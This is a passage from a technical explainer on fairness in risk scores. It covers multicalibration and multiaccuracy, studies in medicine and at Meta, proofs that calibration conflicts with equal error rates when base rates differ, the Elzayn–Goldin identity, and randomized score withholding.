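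The number of people needed to guarantee the result depends heavily on α. In the original analysis it grows with 1/α^5.5, so halving the tolerance requires about 45 times as much data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, report that the best later methods need data in proportion to 1/α³, so halving the tolerance requires eight times as much. The number of groups matters far less, because the requirement grows only with its logarithm. Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 59,048 groups, counting combinations of any number of them. Going from the eight groups in the example to that many multiplies the bound by about five.

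Computing time is a bigger obstacle to long lists, because the basic algorithm checks every group in turn. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes, giving roughly 14 to 28 combinations. The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, so an institution that leaves out disability gets no assurance about disabled people.

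### Multiaccuracy

**Multiaccuracy** is a weaker condition that doesn't use score bands. It requires only that the average score in each listed group be within α of the share of its members who are positive. The algorithm is the same except that it shifts the scores of a whole group at a time.

Multiaccuracy would be enough in the four-way example if the list included the combinations, because everyone in a combination has the same score and the same risk. It isn't enough when the scores within a group are wrong in different directions. In group 2 from the earlier example, 250 people should score 0.8 and 750 should score 0.2. If a tool gave them 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the average score would be 0.35, equal to the group's base rate. These scores would satisfy multiaccuracy, although they are 30 percentage points too low for the 250 people and 10 points too high for the 750.

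Multiaccuracy needs much less data than multicalibration. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis, halving the tolerance requires only about four times as many people. Part of the reason is that the groups stay fixed, while the cells in multicalibration change whenever scores move between bands. The multicalibration algorithm therefore keeps testing the same records in new ways, and each test adds to the risk of treating chance variation as a real error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk by adding random noise to the comparisons, a technique from privacy research.

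### Results in medicine

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) ran the largest medical test, mentioned earlier, in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, with more than a million records per model. They recalibrated two established tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart attacks and strokes and FRAX for bone fractures, across groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Recalibration cut the variance of calibration across the groups by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, fell by about 89% and 76%.

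These improvements are very large, but the conditions were unusually good. Other researchers had developed both tools on other populations, so there was a lot to correct, and the large minimum group size kept noise low. The test patients also came from the same Israeli health organization, Clalit, as the patients used to fit the correction. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes the lack of data from other institutions.

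*Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model when individual-level data are not available* applies the algorithm to a quite different problem. The researchers used it to shift a baseline model until its predictions matched published death rates by age and sex. They had planned to include existing illnesses as well, but dropped them because they doubted the quality of the published figures.

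Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether combinations of attributes need their own corrections. They trained models to predict which emergency patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They then applied multicalibration either to race, ethnicity and gender separately or to their combinations, and repeated the experiment on 100 random 50/50 splits of the data into training and test sets. The table gives the average expected calibration error across the combinations.

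| | Beth Israel Deaconess | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Separate attributes | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting for combinations of attributes worked best at both hospitals, but at Boston Children's about four-fifths of the improvement came from correcting for each attribute separately. The extra benefit varied by group. At Beth Israel Deaconess, moving from separate corrections to correcting for combinations reduced the error from 0.091 to 0.062 for Asian men and from 0.102 to 0.089 for Black women. The models distinguished admitted from discharged patients about as well as before.

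Lett and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.01, but the remaining errors on new patients were six to eight times that. Noise probably explains much of the gap. The algorithm considered groups as small as 0.1% of visits, which is about 80 visits in the training half at Beth Israel Deaconess and 11 at Boston Children's. With 80 visits and an admission rate of 30%, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 5 percentage points. Noise in the test data also inflates expected calibration error, so the true remaining errors may be smaller than measured. The differences between methods were statistically significant, but the 100 splits reuse the same records, so this is weak evidence that the differences would hold at other hospitals.

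The paper also reports lower false-negative rates, but these come from a separate method, not from multicalibration. That method trains the model to reduce the highest false-negative rate in any group. The average rate across combinations fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at Beth Israel Deaconess and from 10.8% to 10.2% at Boston Children's. Multicalibration isn't designed to control error rates, and it can't make them equal while base rates differ, however many groups it covers.

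Patients change over time, and a hospital may want to use a correction that another hospital fitted. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) corrected models for combinations of attributes such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. They tested the corrected models on patients from a different place and period in one experiment, and on a population altered by migration in another. On average across the two experiments, the correction reduced the mean error in the groups by 71.8% and the variance by 70.7%.

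This is encouraging because a correction that had only fitted noise would not have carried over. But the measure was calibration in the large, which compares a group's average score with its observed share of positives. Multiaccuracy corrects exactly that difference, so the result doesn't show whether high and low scores within each group stayed accurate.

### When the extra step is worth it

The medical studies compare multicalibration with leaving a model as it is. Data held back for the correction can't be used to train the model, so a harder test is whether multicalibration beats simpler ways of using the same data. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets with ten kinds of models, from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and let the uncorrected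 models train on the held-back data too.

Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be fairly well calibrated within the groups, without any extra step. On some tasks, an ordinary correction such as isotonic regression, fitted to everyone at once, gave better calibration across the groups than the algorithms designed for overlapping groups. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) concluded from these results that recalibrating for groups does little for tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns), and included images and text in its own tests.

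Ordinary training often suffices because shifting a model's scores in a cell where they are wrong lowers its squared error. A model flexible enough to represent that shift will usually have found it during training if it had enough data. In the four-way example, a logistic regression with age and sex as separate inputs can't represent the needed shifts and would give everyone 0.3. A more flexible model could learn the four different rates. However, the theory doesn't establish whether ordinary training is enough for a particular model because, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out, it doesn't identify which groups are covered.

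*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) fits this explanation. It finds that the correction is especially useful for models trained without complete records of who was positive, because their errors are larger to begin with.

Engineers at Meta reached a more favorable conclusion about multicalibration in general. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta has applied to hundreds of models. Users name the attributes that matter but don't have to list groups. The method trains a set of decision trees on people's attributes and current scores to find groups whose scores are wrong, then corrects those scores. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving on held-out data.

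Tax and colleagues compared methods on 11 public datasets by how much each reduced the worst miscalibration in any group, measured relative to the noise expected in a group of that size. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring multi-calibration* that without this adjustment, such measures mostly reflect noise. The table shows the average reductions, first for a large collection of automatically generated groups and then for a list of fewer than 15.

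| | Many generated groups | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression for everyone together | 9.6% | 16% |

Tax and colleagues say that this contradicts Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The starting model was always a logistic regression, which misses many patterns that decision trees can find, so some of the improvement comes from adding a more flexible model. The benefit also varied, from 93% on a census dataset with 3.2 million people to 4% on a credit dataset with 30,000 and 2.8% on a medical dataset with 11,079. The smallest dataset showed little sign of miscalibration to begin with.

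Meta's live tests avoid the first problem, because the existing models already used decision trees and Platt scaling. MCGrad performed significantly better on 24 of the 27 models. This is the best evidence that the extra step can help a good model when data are plentiful, but the tests measured the models' overall performance, so they don't show how much calibration improved for any demographic group.

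A hospital or court with tens of thousands of records can reasonably start with an ordinary correction, then check the important combinations of groups on held-out data. If some are still off by clearly more than chance would explain, multicalibration is worth trying. The result needs the same check, since even Meta's method sometimes made calibration worse. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it reduced expected calibration error for 86%, and by about half for the typical model, but the error rose by 7.6% or more for a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues looked at a sample of the failures and traced most to mistakes in the data setup, such as training and test records from different populations.

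## Why calibrated scores cannot have equal error rates when base rates differ

It takes only a little arithmetic to prove that calibration within groups conflicts with equal generalized error rates when base rates differ.

### The proof

Here h is a person's score, μ is the base rate of their group, and c_fp and c_fn are the group's generalized false-positive and false-negative rates. E[·] is the average over everyone in the group.

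Take n people in one group who all score p. If the score is calibrated, np of them are positive and n(1 − p) are negative. A perfect score would give the negatives 0, but together they hold n(1 − p) · p. A perfect score would give the positives 1, but each of them is 1 − p short, so together they are np · (1 − p) short. These two amounts are the same. Adding them up over all the scores in the group and dividing by the size of the group gives

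(1 − μ) · c_fp = μ · c_fn = E[h(1 − h)],

because negatives are a share 1 − μ of the group and hold c_fp each on average, while positives are a share μ and fall short by c_fn each on average.

In the earlier example, both amounts are 160 in each group. In group 2, for instance, the positives' scores fall short of 1 by a total of 200 × 0.2 + 150 × 0.8 = 160.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score held by negatives | 160 | 160 |
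| Number of negatives | 500 | 650 |
| Generalized false-positive rate | 0.32 | 0.246 |
| Total shortfall of positives | 160 | 160 |
| Number of positives | 500 | 350 |
| Generalized false-negative rate | 0.32 | 0.457 |

Within each group, the same total is divided by the number of negatives to get the false-positive rate and by the number of positives to get the false-negative rate. Group 2 has many negatives and few positives, so its false-positive rate is low and its false-negative rate is high. The argument does not require the two groups to have equal totals. Both totals are 160 here only because 0.8 and 0.2 give the same value of p(1 − p).

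Now suppose both rates are equal across the groups. If c_fp is not zero, we can rearrange the equation to get c_fn / c_fp = (1 − μ) / μ. The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The base rates can therefore differ only if c_fp is zero. Then c_fn is also zero, so every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1.

The argument requires only that each group's average score match its base rate, not full calibration, because this is enough to make (1 − μ) · c_fp equal μ · c_fn. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that uses only average scores. The proof also covers a result by Stewart and colleagues (2024), who found that the conflict remains when the average scores miss the base rates by the same amount in both groups.

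### Two lines that meet at perfect prediction

Pleiss and colleagues graph the equation with the generalized false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the generalized false-negative rate on the vertical axis, so a model's performance in one group is a single point. A perfect predictor is at the origin, where both rates are zero. A predictor that gives everyone the same score c has a false-positive rate of c and a false-negative rate of 1 − c. These uninformative predictors form a diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and any useful model lies below it.

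Calibration restricts each group to a straight line,

c_fn = (1 − μ)/μ · c_fp.

The line starts at the origin and ends on the diagonal at (μ, 1 − μ), the point for the base-rate predictor. Group 1's line has a slope of 1 and ends at (0.50, 0.50). Group 2's line is steeper, with a slope of 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.86, and ends at (0.35, 0.65).

A group's position along its line shows how informative the score is for its members. In the example, group 1 is at (0.32, 0.32), 36% of the way from the base-rate predictor to a perfect predictor at the origin. Group 2 is at (0.246, 0.457), 30% of the way. Making a calibrated score more accurate for a group moves the group toward the origin, which lowers both of its error rates.

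Equal error rates would put both groups at the same point, but the groups' lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin. An institution can sometimes equalize one of the two rates by moving a group along its line, but it can't equalize both. Pleiss and colleagues prove that it can't equalize any two different weighted sums of the rates either.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

Matsui Smola and Smola trace this conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that several definitions of a fair school or employment test could not all hold at once. The modern version for risk scores is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which allows exceptions only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

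Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds even if the exact share of positives is known among people with any given set of features. It also allows scores to depend on group membership and to be assigned partly at random. So a bigger dataset or a better algorithm can't remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. The theorem also applies to probability estimates by human judges or doctors.

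Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a test for carriers of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test must have at least one of three flaws: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, it gives non-carriers of one sex a higher average risk than non-carriers of the other, or it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

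Equal base rates permit equal error rates but don't guarantee them. Suppose that half the members of each of two groups are positive. A calibrated model splits the first group evenly between scores of 0.8 and 0.2, but has less information about the second and splits it evenly between 0.6 and 0.4. Both groups lie on the same line relating the two generalized error rates, but both rates are 0.32 in the first group and 0.48 in the second. The model's predictions are therefore worse for both positives and negatives in the second group.

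Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would make the error rates equal, but the score would be useless. The most accurate calibrated score gives each person the probability that their features imply. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if this score has unequal generalized error rates, any calibrated score with equal ones is less accurate.

They also work out when an informative score can meet all the conditions. If one informative calibrated score favors the first group and another favors the second, the scorer can use one for a random share of people and the other for the rest, choosing the share so that the advantages cancel. Without this randomization, people with the same features must get the same score. Deciding whether any informative score meets the conditions is then NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

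### Yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Her formula comes from counting the people with a flag. A group of N people has Nμ positives, and the decision flags Nμ(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false-negative rate. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged negatives for every flagged positive. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − μ) negatives gives the false-positive rate:

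FPR = μ/(1 − μ) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

In the example, precision is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 0.538 × 0.25 × 0.571 = 0.077 for group 2, which matches the original count.

If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, only the first factor can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. With group 1's precision and false-negative rate, group 2 would have a false-positive rate of 10.8% instead of 20%.

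Chouldechova applied the formula to the COMPAS data, holding precision for Black defendants at the 59% observed for white defendants. For both groups to have the same false-positive rate, the false-negative rate for Black defendants (the share of reoffenders the tool misses) would have to rise from the actual 28% to around 70%.

Matsui Smola and Smola identify two exceptions to Chouldechova's result, a test that flags no positives and a test that flags no negatives. The second exception doesn't require perfect prediction. A test that flags 60% of the positives in each group and no negatives has perfect precision and equal error rates, whatever the base rates. This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because the share of positives among unflagged people still differs by group. With base rates of 50% and 35%, that share is about 29% in the first group and 18% in the second.

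Because calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision, a calibrated score can have equal error rates at a single cutoff. Suppose a new test flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups of the example. It flags 400 positives and 100 negatives in group 1, and 280 positives and 130 negatives in group 2. Now turn the result into a score by giving each person the share of positives among members of their group with the same test result:

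| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people the test flags | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Generalized false-positive rate | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Generalized false-negative rate | 0.32 | 0.43 |

This score is calibrated within each group, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives both groups a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 20%. But at a cutoff of 0.7, the institution flags nobody in group 2. If error rates matched at every cutoff, the groups would also have the same average score among negatives and the same average score among positives, which the theorem rules out. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) with showing that scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates.

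### When the conditions hold only roughly

No real score is exactly calibrated, and few people would insist on exactly equal error rates. To see how much a little tolerance helps, suppose positives and negatives in group 2 had the same average scores as in group 1, 0.68 and 0.32 respectively. Group 2's overall average would then be 0.35 × 0.68 + 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.446. Calibration requires this average to equal the group's base rate of 0.35, so group 2's scores would have to be 0.096 lower on average.

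The same reasoning gives a general formula for calibrated scores:

(μ₁ − μ₂) · (c_fp + c_fn) = μ₂ · D₁ + (1 − μ₂) · D₀.

Here c_fp and c_fn are group 1's error rates. D₁ is the average score of group 1's positives minus that of group 2's positives, and D₀ is the same difference for negatives. In the example, the left side is 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.096, and the right side is 0.35 × 0.137 + 0.65 × 0.074 = 0.096. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version that also covers miscalibrated scores. It adds one term to the right side, which is group 1's base rate minus its average score, less the same difference for group 2.

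The size of the conflict therefore depends on the difference in base rates and on how inaccurate the score is. Keeping both D₁ and D₀ within 1 percentage point in the example would require a calibrated score whose generalized error rates sum to at most 0.01/0.15 = 0.067, about a tenth of group 1's current 0.64. If the base rates differed by only 1 point, a score with the current error rates would need an average difference of 0.6 points, which hardly anyone would notice. The institution could instead give up some calibration. If group 1 stays calibrated, equal error rates require group 2's average score to be 9.6 points above its base rate.

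Kleinberg and colleagues proved an earlier approximate version. Suppose that calibration and both equalities hold within a relative tolerance of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score among positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105. Two groups whose base rates differ by more than 10.5 percentage points can then satisfy the conditions only if their positives score at least 0.895 on average. Positives in the example average 0.68 and 0.54, which is below that threshold. For a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, so the theorem rules out little at that tolerance.

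In Pleiss and colleagues' geometric picture, a small calibration error widens each group's line into a narrow band. The groups can be at the same point only where the bands overlap, which is near the origin if the slopes differ clearly. Pleiss and colleagues also bound how far from perfect such a score can be, but the bound is extremely loose. With the base rates in the example, it limits the error rates to about 457,000 times the tolerance, so it rules nothing out unless the tolerance is around two in a million or smaller. They say they intended the bound only to show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions are slightly violated, not to be tight.

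For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova let precision for Black defendants vary by 5, 10 or 12.5 points around the 59% for white defendants, and found that even small differences in precision allow a wide range of error rates. But by her formula, matching both of the white defendants' error rates would require precision of about 70% for Black defendants, 11 points higher than for white defendants.

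### An identity that includes accuracy

Elzayn and Goldin combine miscalibration and unequal error rates into one total and show that this total depends on the score's accuracy. They assume the score is calibrated overall, meaning that a share p of all people who score p, across both groups, are positive. The score need not be calibrated within each group.

The identity uses D₁ and D₀ from above, and a third difference, C(p), for each score p. This is the share of positives among group 1's members who score p, minus the same share in group 2. Each difference has a weight, w = s · q(1 − q), where s is the share of the whole population to which the comparison applies and q is the share of those people who belong to group 1. The weight is zero where only one group is present. The identity is

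w₁D₁ + w₀D₀ + Σ w(p)C(p) = MSE · (g₁ − g₀).

The first two terms are the weighted error imbalance, and the sum over scores is the weighted miscalibration. MSE is the mean squared error, also called the Brier score, with outcomes coded as 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. g₁ is group 1's share of all positives, and g₀ is its share of all negatives.

The derivation uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Let Y be the outcome, and let G be 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 2. Among any set of people, the covariance of G with another quantity is q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' averages of that quantity, where q is group 1's share of the set. Each weighted difference in the identity is therefore a covariance among people with the same outcome or the same score, multiplied by those people's share of the population. From here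 on, μ is the base rate of the whole population.

1. Split the covariance of Y and G into a part within scores and a part between scores. The part within scores is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated overall, the average outcome at each score is the score itself, so the part between scores is Cov(h, G). The weighted miscalibration is therefore Cov(Y, G) − Cov(h, G).
2. Split Cov(h, G) into a part within outcomes and a part between outcomes. The part within outcomes is the weighted error imbalance. The part between outcomes is μ(1 − μ)(m₁ − m₀)(g₁ − g₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of all positives and all negatives.
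3. By the same formula, Cov(Y, G) = μ(1 − μ)(g₁ − g₀), since the outcome itself differs by exactly 1 between positives and negatives.
4. Add the two weighted totals. Cov(h, G) drops out except for its part between outcomes, which leaves μ(1 − μ)(1 − m₁ + m₀)(g₁ − g₀).
5. The factor 1 − m₁ + m₀ is the sum of the two generalized error rates for the whole population. By the equation that opened the proof, applied to everyone together, this sum is E[h(1 − h)] / (μ(1 − μ)). The total is therefore E[h(1 − h)] · (g₁ − g₀).
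6. Among people who score p, a share p have a squared error of (1 − p)² and the rest have a squared error of p². The average is p(1 − p), so E[h(1 − h)] is the mean squared error.

In the example, the mean squared error is 0.16. Group 1 makes up 500 of the 850 positives (58.8%) and 500 of the 1,150 negatives (43.5%), a difference of 0.153. The total is 0.16 × 0.153, or about 0.025. Because the score is calibrated within each group, the total is all error imbalance, with 0.014 from the positives and 0.010 from the negatives.

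Suppose the new test instead uses the same scores for both groups. Everyone with a flag gets a score of 0.75, the share of positives among all flagged people, and everyone else gets 0.16, the share among all unflagged people. The error rates are then equal at every cutoff, but the scores are no longer calibrated within groups, because they are too low for group 1 and too high for group 2.

| | Original score | New test with shared scores |
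|---|---|---|
| Weighted error imbalance | 0.0246 | 0 |
| Weighted miscalibration | 0 | 0.0242 |
| Mean squared error × 0.153 | 0.0246 | 0.0242 |

Elzayn and Goldin call the right side of the identity the "total unfairness budget". If every difference on the left is zero, the right side must be zero too, which requires perfect prediction or equal base rates. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is therefore a special case of the identity.

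If a score stays calibrated overall, the identity also implies that making it more accurate reduces total unfairness, which qualifies the common view that fairness requires giving up accuracy. An adjustment that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that makes the score less accurate increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin's tests on four datasets agree closely with the identity.

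The identity can fail if the scores are not calibrated overall. The first faulty tool from earlier, which gave group 2 scores of 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, violates this assumption. For that tool, the left side is 0.070 and the right side is 0.028. The weighted miscalibration is zero even though group 2's scores are badly wrong, because the two groups have no scores in common to compare. Recalibrating everyone together is usually enough to satisfy the assumption. Elzayn and Goldin did this in their experiments, but they caution that the calibration may not last when the population changes.

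The total can also hide serious differences, because positive and negative terms cancel. In the earlier case with equal base rates, one group scored 0.8 or 0.2 and the other 0.6 or 0.4. The first group's positives score 0.16 higher on average than the second's, and its negatives score 0.16 lower. The weights are the same, so the total is zero, although the second group clearly gets worse predictions. Elzayn and Goldin stress that this cancellation is a mathematical fact, not an ethical judgment. A regulator who cares about the largest difference, or the sum of the absolute differences, has to measure that separately.

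### Outcomes that are not yes or no

Some models predict an amount, such as a patient's medical costs or the fraction of a loan that a customer will repay. Elzayn and Goldin extend calibration and balance to such outcomes. Calibration within groups requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome in each group, and balance requires people with the same outcome to have the same average prediction across groups. For these outcomes, the two standards do not always conflict.

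Their example can be put in terms of loans. Suppose that the fraction of a loan that customers repay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a model can predict only whether a customer will repay more than half. It assigns a score of 0.75 to those who will and 0.25 to the rest. Group 1 makes up 90% of the customers who repay more than half and 10% of the others, but within each of these two sets, group membership is unrelated to the fraction repaid. On average, group 1 repays 0.70 of its loans and group 2 repays 0.30.

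The predictions are calibrated because, in both groups, customers with a prediction of 0.75 repay 0.75 on average, and those with a prediction of 0.25 repay 0.25 on average. They are also balanced because customers who repay the same fraction get the same prediction, whatever their group. Yet the groups have different average outcomes, and the model is far from perfect.

For such outcomes, the total in the identity is a covariance rather than the mean squared error times a difference in group shares. The covariance is between group 1's share of the people with each outcome and the average prediction error among those people. In the loan example, predictions are too low for people who repay 0.9 and too high for people who repay 0.6, but group 1 makes up 90% of both, so the covariance is zero. It can't be zero for a yes-or-no outcome if the calibrated score is imperfect and base rates differ,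 because the score is then too low on average for positives and too high for negatives, and group 1's share differs between positives and negatives. When the outcome is an amount, the total also depends less directly on accuracy, and a more accurate model can have a larger total.

The conflict can return if the lender asks a yes-or-no question about the same customers. If positives are those who repay at least three-quarters of the loan, the base rates are 45% in group 1 and 5% in group 2. Based on its information, the model gives a score of 0.5 to everyone in the upper half and 0 to everyone in the lower half. Positives score 0.5 in both groups, but negatives average 0.41 in group 1 and 0.03 in group 2.

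The loan example also depends on an unusual model, whose prediction jumps by 0.5 between a customer who repays 49% and one who repays 51%. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns when the outcome is an amount, under two further conditions. Group 1's share must only rise, or only fall, as the outcome increases, and the average predictions for any two outcomes must be no further apart than the outcomes themselves. A model can then satisfy both standards only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Models based on noisy records tend to give predictions closer to the average, so the second condition is plausible for many of them, though it depends on how the developer fits the model.

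## Keeping calibration and equalizing one error rate

When base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score can't equalize both generalized error rates, but it can sometimes equalize one. Pleiss and colleagues showed when this is possible and gave a method that picks members of the better-served group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. They also proved that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates. This result made them doubt that institutions should try to combine calibration with an equalized error rate.

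### Choosing a cost

The institution first decides how much each kind of error matters. It expresses this as a cost, which it computes for each group:

g = a · c_fp + b · c_fn.

Here c_fp and c_fn are the group's generalized false-positive and false-negative rates. The weights a and b can't be negative, at least one must be above zero, and they may depend on the group's base rate. The relaxed goal is a score that is calibrated in both groups and has the same g in both.

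A court that mainly wants to avoid overestimating the risk of defendants who won't reoffend would set a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the cost equal to the false-positive rate. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing disease would set a = 0 and b = 1. The table shows four possible costs for the earlier example, where the base rates are 0.50 and 0.35 and everyone scores 0.8 or 0.2.

| Cost | Group 1 | Group 2 | Better-served group |
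|---|---|---|---|
| False positives only (a = 1, b = 0) | 0.320 | 0.246 | Group 2 |
| False negatives only (a = 0, b = 1) | 0.320 | 0.457 | Group 1 |
| Sum of the two rates (a = b = 1) | 0.640 | 0.703 | Group 1 |
| Average error per person (a = 1 − μ, b = μ) | 0.320 | 0.320 | Neither |

The scores are the same in every row, so the choice of cost function alone determines which group counts as better served and whether there is a disparity to correct.

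Pleiss and colleagues assume that both scores are already calibrated and as accurate as the available data allow. The institution then can't lower the cost in the worse-served group, so it has to raise the cost in the better-served group. It can raise that cost only as far as the cost of the base-rate predictor, which is the highest of any calibrated score. The institution can therefore equalize the costs and keep both scores calibrated only if the worse-served group's cost is no higher than the base-rate predictor's cost in the better-served group.

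The base-rate predictor's false-positive rate equals the base rate, since every negative gets that score. Group 1's false-positive rate is 0.32 and the limit in group 2 is 0.35, so the two rates can just be equalized without losing calibration. If group 2's base rate were 0.30, they could not be, because even giving everyone in group 2 that score would produce a lower false-positive rate than group 1's.

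The condition can also be read as a minimum accuracy for the group with the higher base rate. False positive rates can be equalized only if that group's score is at least 1 − μ₂/μ₁ of the way from the base-rate predictor to perfect prediction. In the example, the minimum is 30%, and group 1's score meets it at 36%. If group 2's base rate were 0.30, the minimum would be 40%, and group 1's score would fall short.

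Equalizing the sum of the two error rates is always possible. The base-rate predictor's rates sum to μ + (1 − μ) = 1 in every group, and any informative calibrated score has a smaller sum.

### Withholding scores at random

The algorithm needs records that the developer didn't use for training:

1. Estimate the cost in each group, and the base rate of the better-served group.
2. Compute α = (g_worse − g_better) / (g_base − g_better), where g_base is the cost of the base-rate predictor in the better-served group.
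3. Replace the score of each member of the better-served group with the group's base rate, with probability α.
4. Leave all other scores as they are.

Because costs are averages, giving a random share α of the group the base-rate prediction and leaving the rest unchanged makes the group's cost (1 − α) · g_better + α · g_base. Setting this equal to g_worse and solving for α gives the formula.

To equalize false positives in the example, α has to be (0.320 − 0.246) / (0.350 − 0.246) = 0.71. About 711 of the 1,000 people in group 2 get 0.35 in place of their own scores. To equalize false negatives, α has to be (0.457 − 0.320) / (0.500 − 0.320) = 0.76, and about 762 people in group 1 get 0.50.

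| | Original scores | Equal false positives | Equal false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, group 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.457 |
| False-positive rate, group 2 | 0.246 | 0.320 | 0.246 |
| Gap in false positives | 0.074 | 0 | 0.211 |
| False-negative rate, group 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.457 |
| False-negative rate, group 2 | 0.457 | 0.594 | 0.457 |
| Gap in false negatives | 0.137 | 0.274 | 0 |

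Neither choice lowers any error rate in either group. Equalizing false positives doubles the gap in false negatives, and equalizing false negatives nearly triples the gap in false positives. Equalizing the sum of the two rates removes far fewer scores, those of 18% of group 1. It leaves a gap of 0.105 in each rate, with one group higher on false positives and the other higher on false negatives.

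Pleiss and colleagues write that equalizing one error rate necessarily widens the gap in the other. This is true when each group has the higher rate for one type of error, as in the example. If one group has the higher rate for both types, and the base rates are close, withholding scores from the other group can narrow both gaps.

The scores stay calibrated because the random draw doesn't depend on anything about the person. The 711 people who get 0.35 are a random sample of group 2, so about 35% of them are positive. Of the 250 people who scored 0.8, about 72 keep that score, and about 80% of those are still positive. If the original score was somewhat miscalibrated, the method reduces the average calibration error by a share α, because fewer people keep a wrong score. Someone auditing only calibration would see this as an improvement, although the score has become less informative.

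### Why no calibrated solution has lower error

The equation from the proof of the conflict gives a short argument. For a calibrated score, (1 − μ) · c_fp and μ · c_fn are both equal to V = E[h(1 − h)], the average of h(1 − h) over the group. The cost is therefore

g = (a/(1 − μ) + b/μ) · V.

Within a group, the factor in brackets is constant, so the cost and both error rates rise and fall together, and setting the cost determines both rates. The formula also explains the limit on the cost, because V = μ − E[h²] is largest when the scores don't vary, and the only calibrated score that doesn't vary is the base rate.

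In any other calibrated solution with equal costs, the worse-served group's cost can't be lower, by assumption. If it stays the same, the other group's cost must match it, which gives that group exactly the error rates that random withholding produces. If it rises, both groups have higher error rates than before.

An institution could avoid the random draw by instead dropping an informative input for the whole better-served group. But if the resulting scores are calibrated and have the required cost, the group's generalized error rates are the same as under random withholding.

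The argument assumes that nobody can improve the score for the worse-served group. A new input that made group 1's score more accurate would lower group 1's false-positive rate, and fewer people in group 2 would have to lose their scores.

Equalizing a second cost as well is much harder. Equal false-positive rates require V₁/V₂ = (1 − μ₁)/(1 − μ₂), which is 0.77 in the example. Equal false-negative rates require V₁/V₂ = μ₁/μ₂, which is 1.43. Both rates can be equal across the groups only if V₁ and V₂ are zero, which means perfect prediction. The same is true of any two costs that weight the errors in different proportions, provided that each cost uses the same weights in both groups.

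Pleiss and colleagues state the theorem more broadly, for weights that can depend on the base rate, but their proof overlooks an exception to this version. Suppose the cost counts errors per member of the group, with a = r · (1 − μ) and b = s · μ for some constants r and s. Then g = (r + s) · V, so the groups' costs are equal whenever V₁ = V₂, whatever r and s are. The original scores in the example meet this condition. Each group's cost is 0.32 if the two errors count equally and 0.64 if false negatives count three times as much, so both costs are equal across groups even though prediction is far from perfect.

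### Equal averages and unequal decisions

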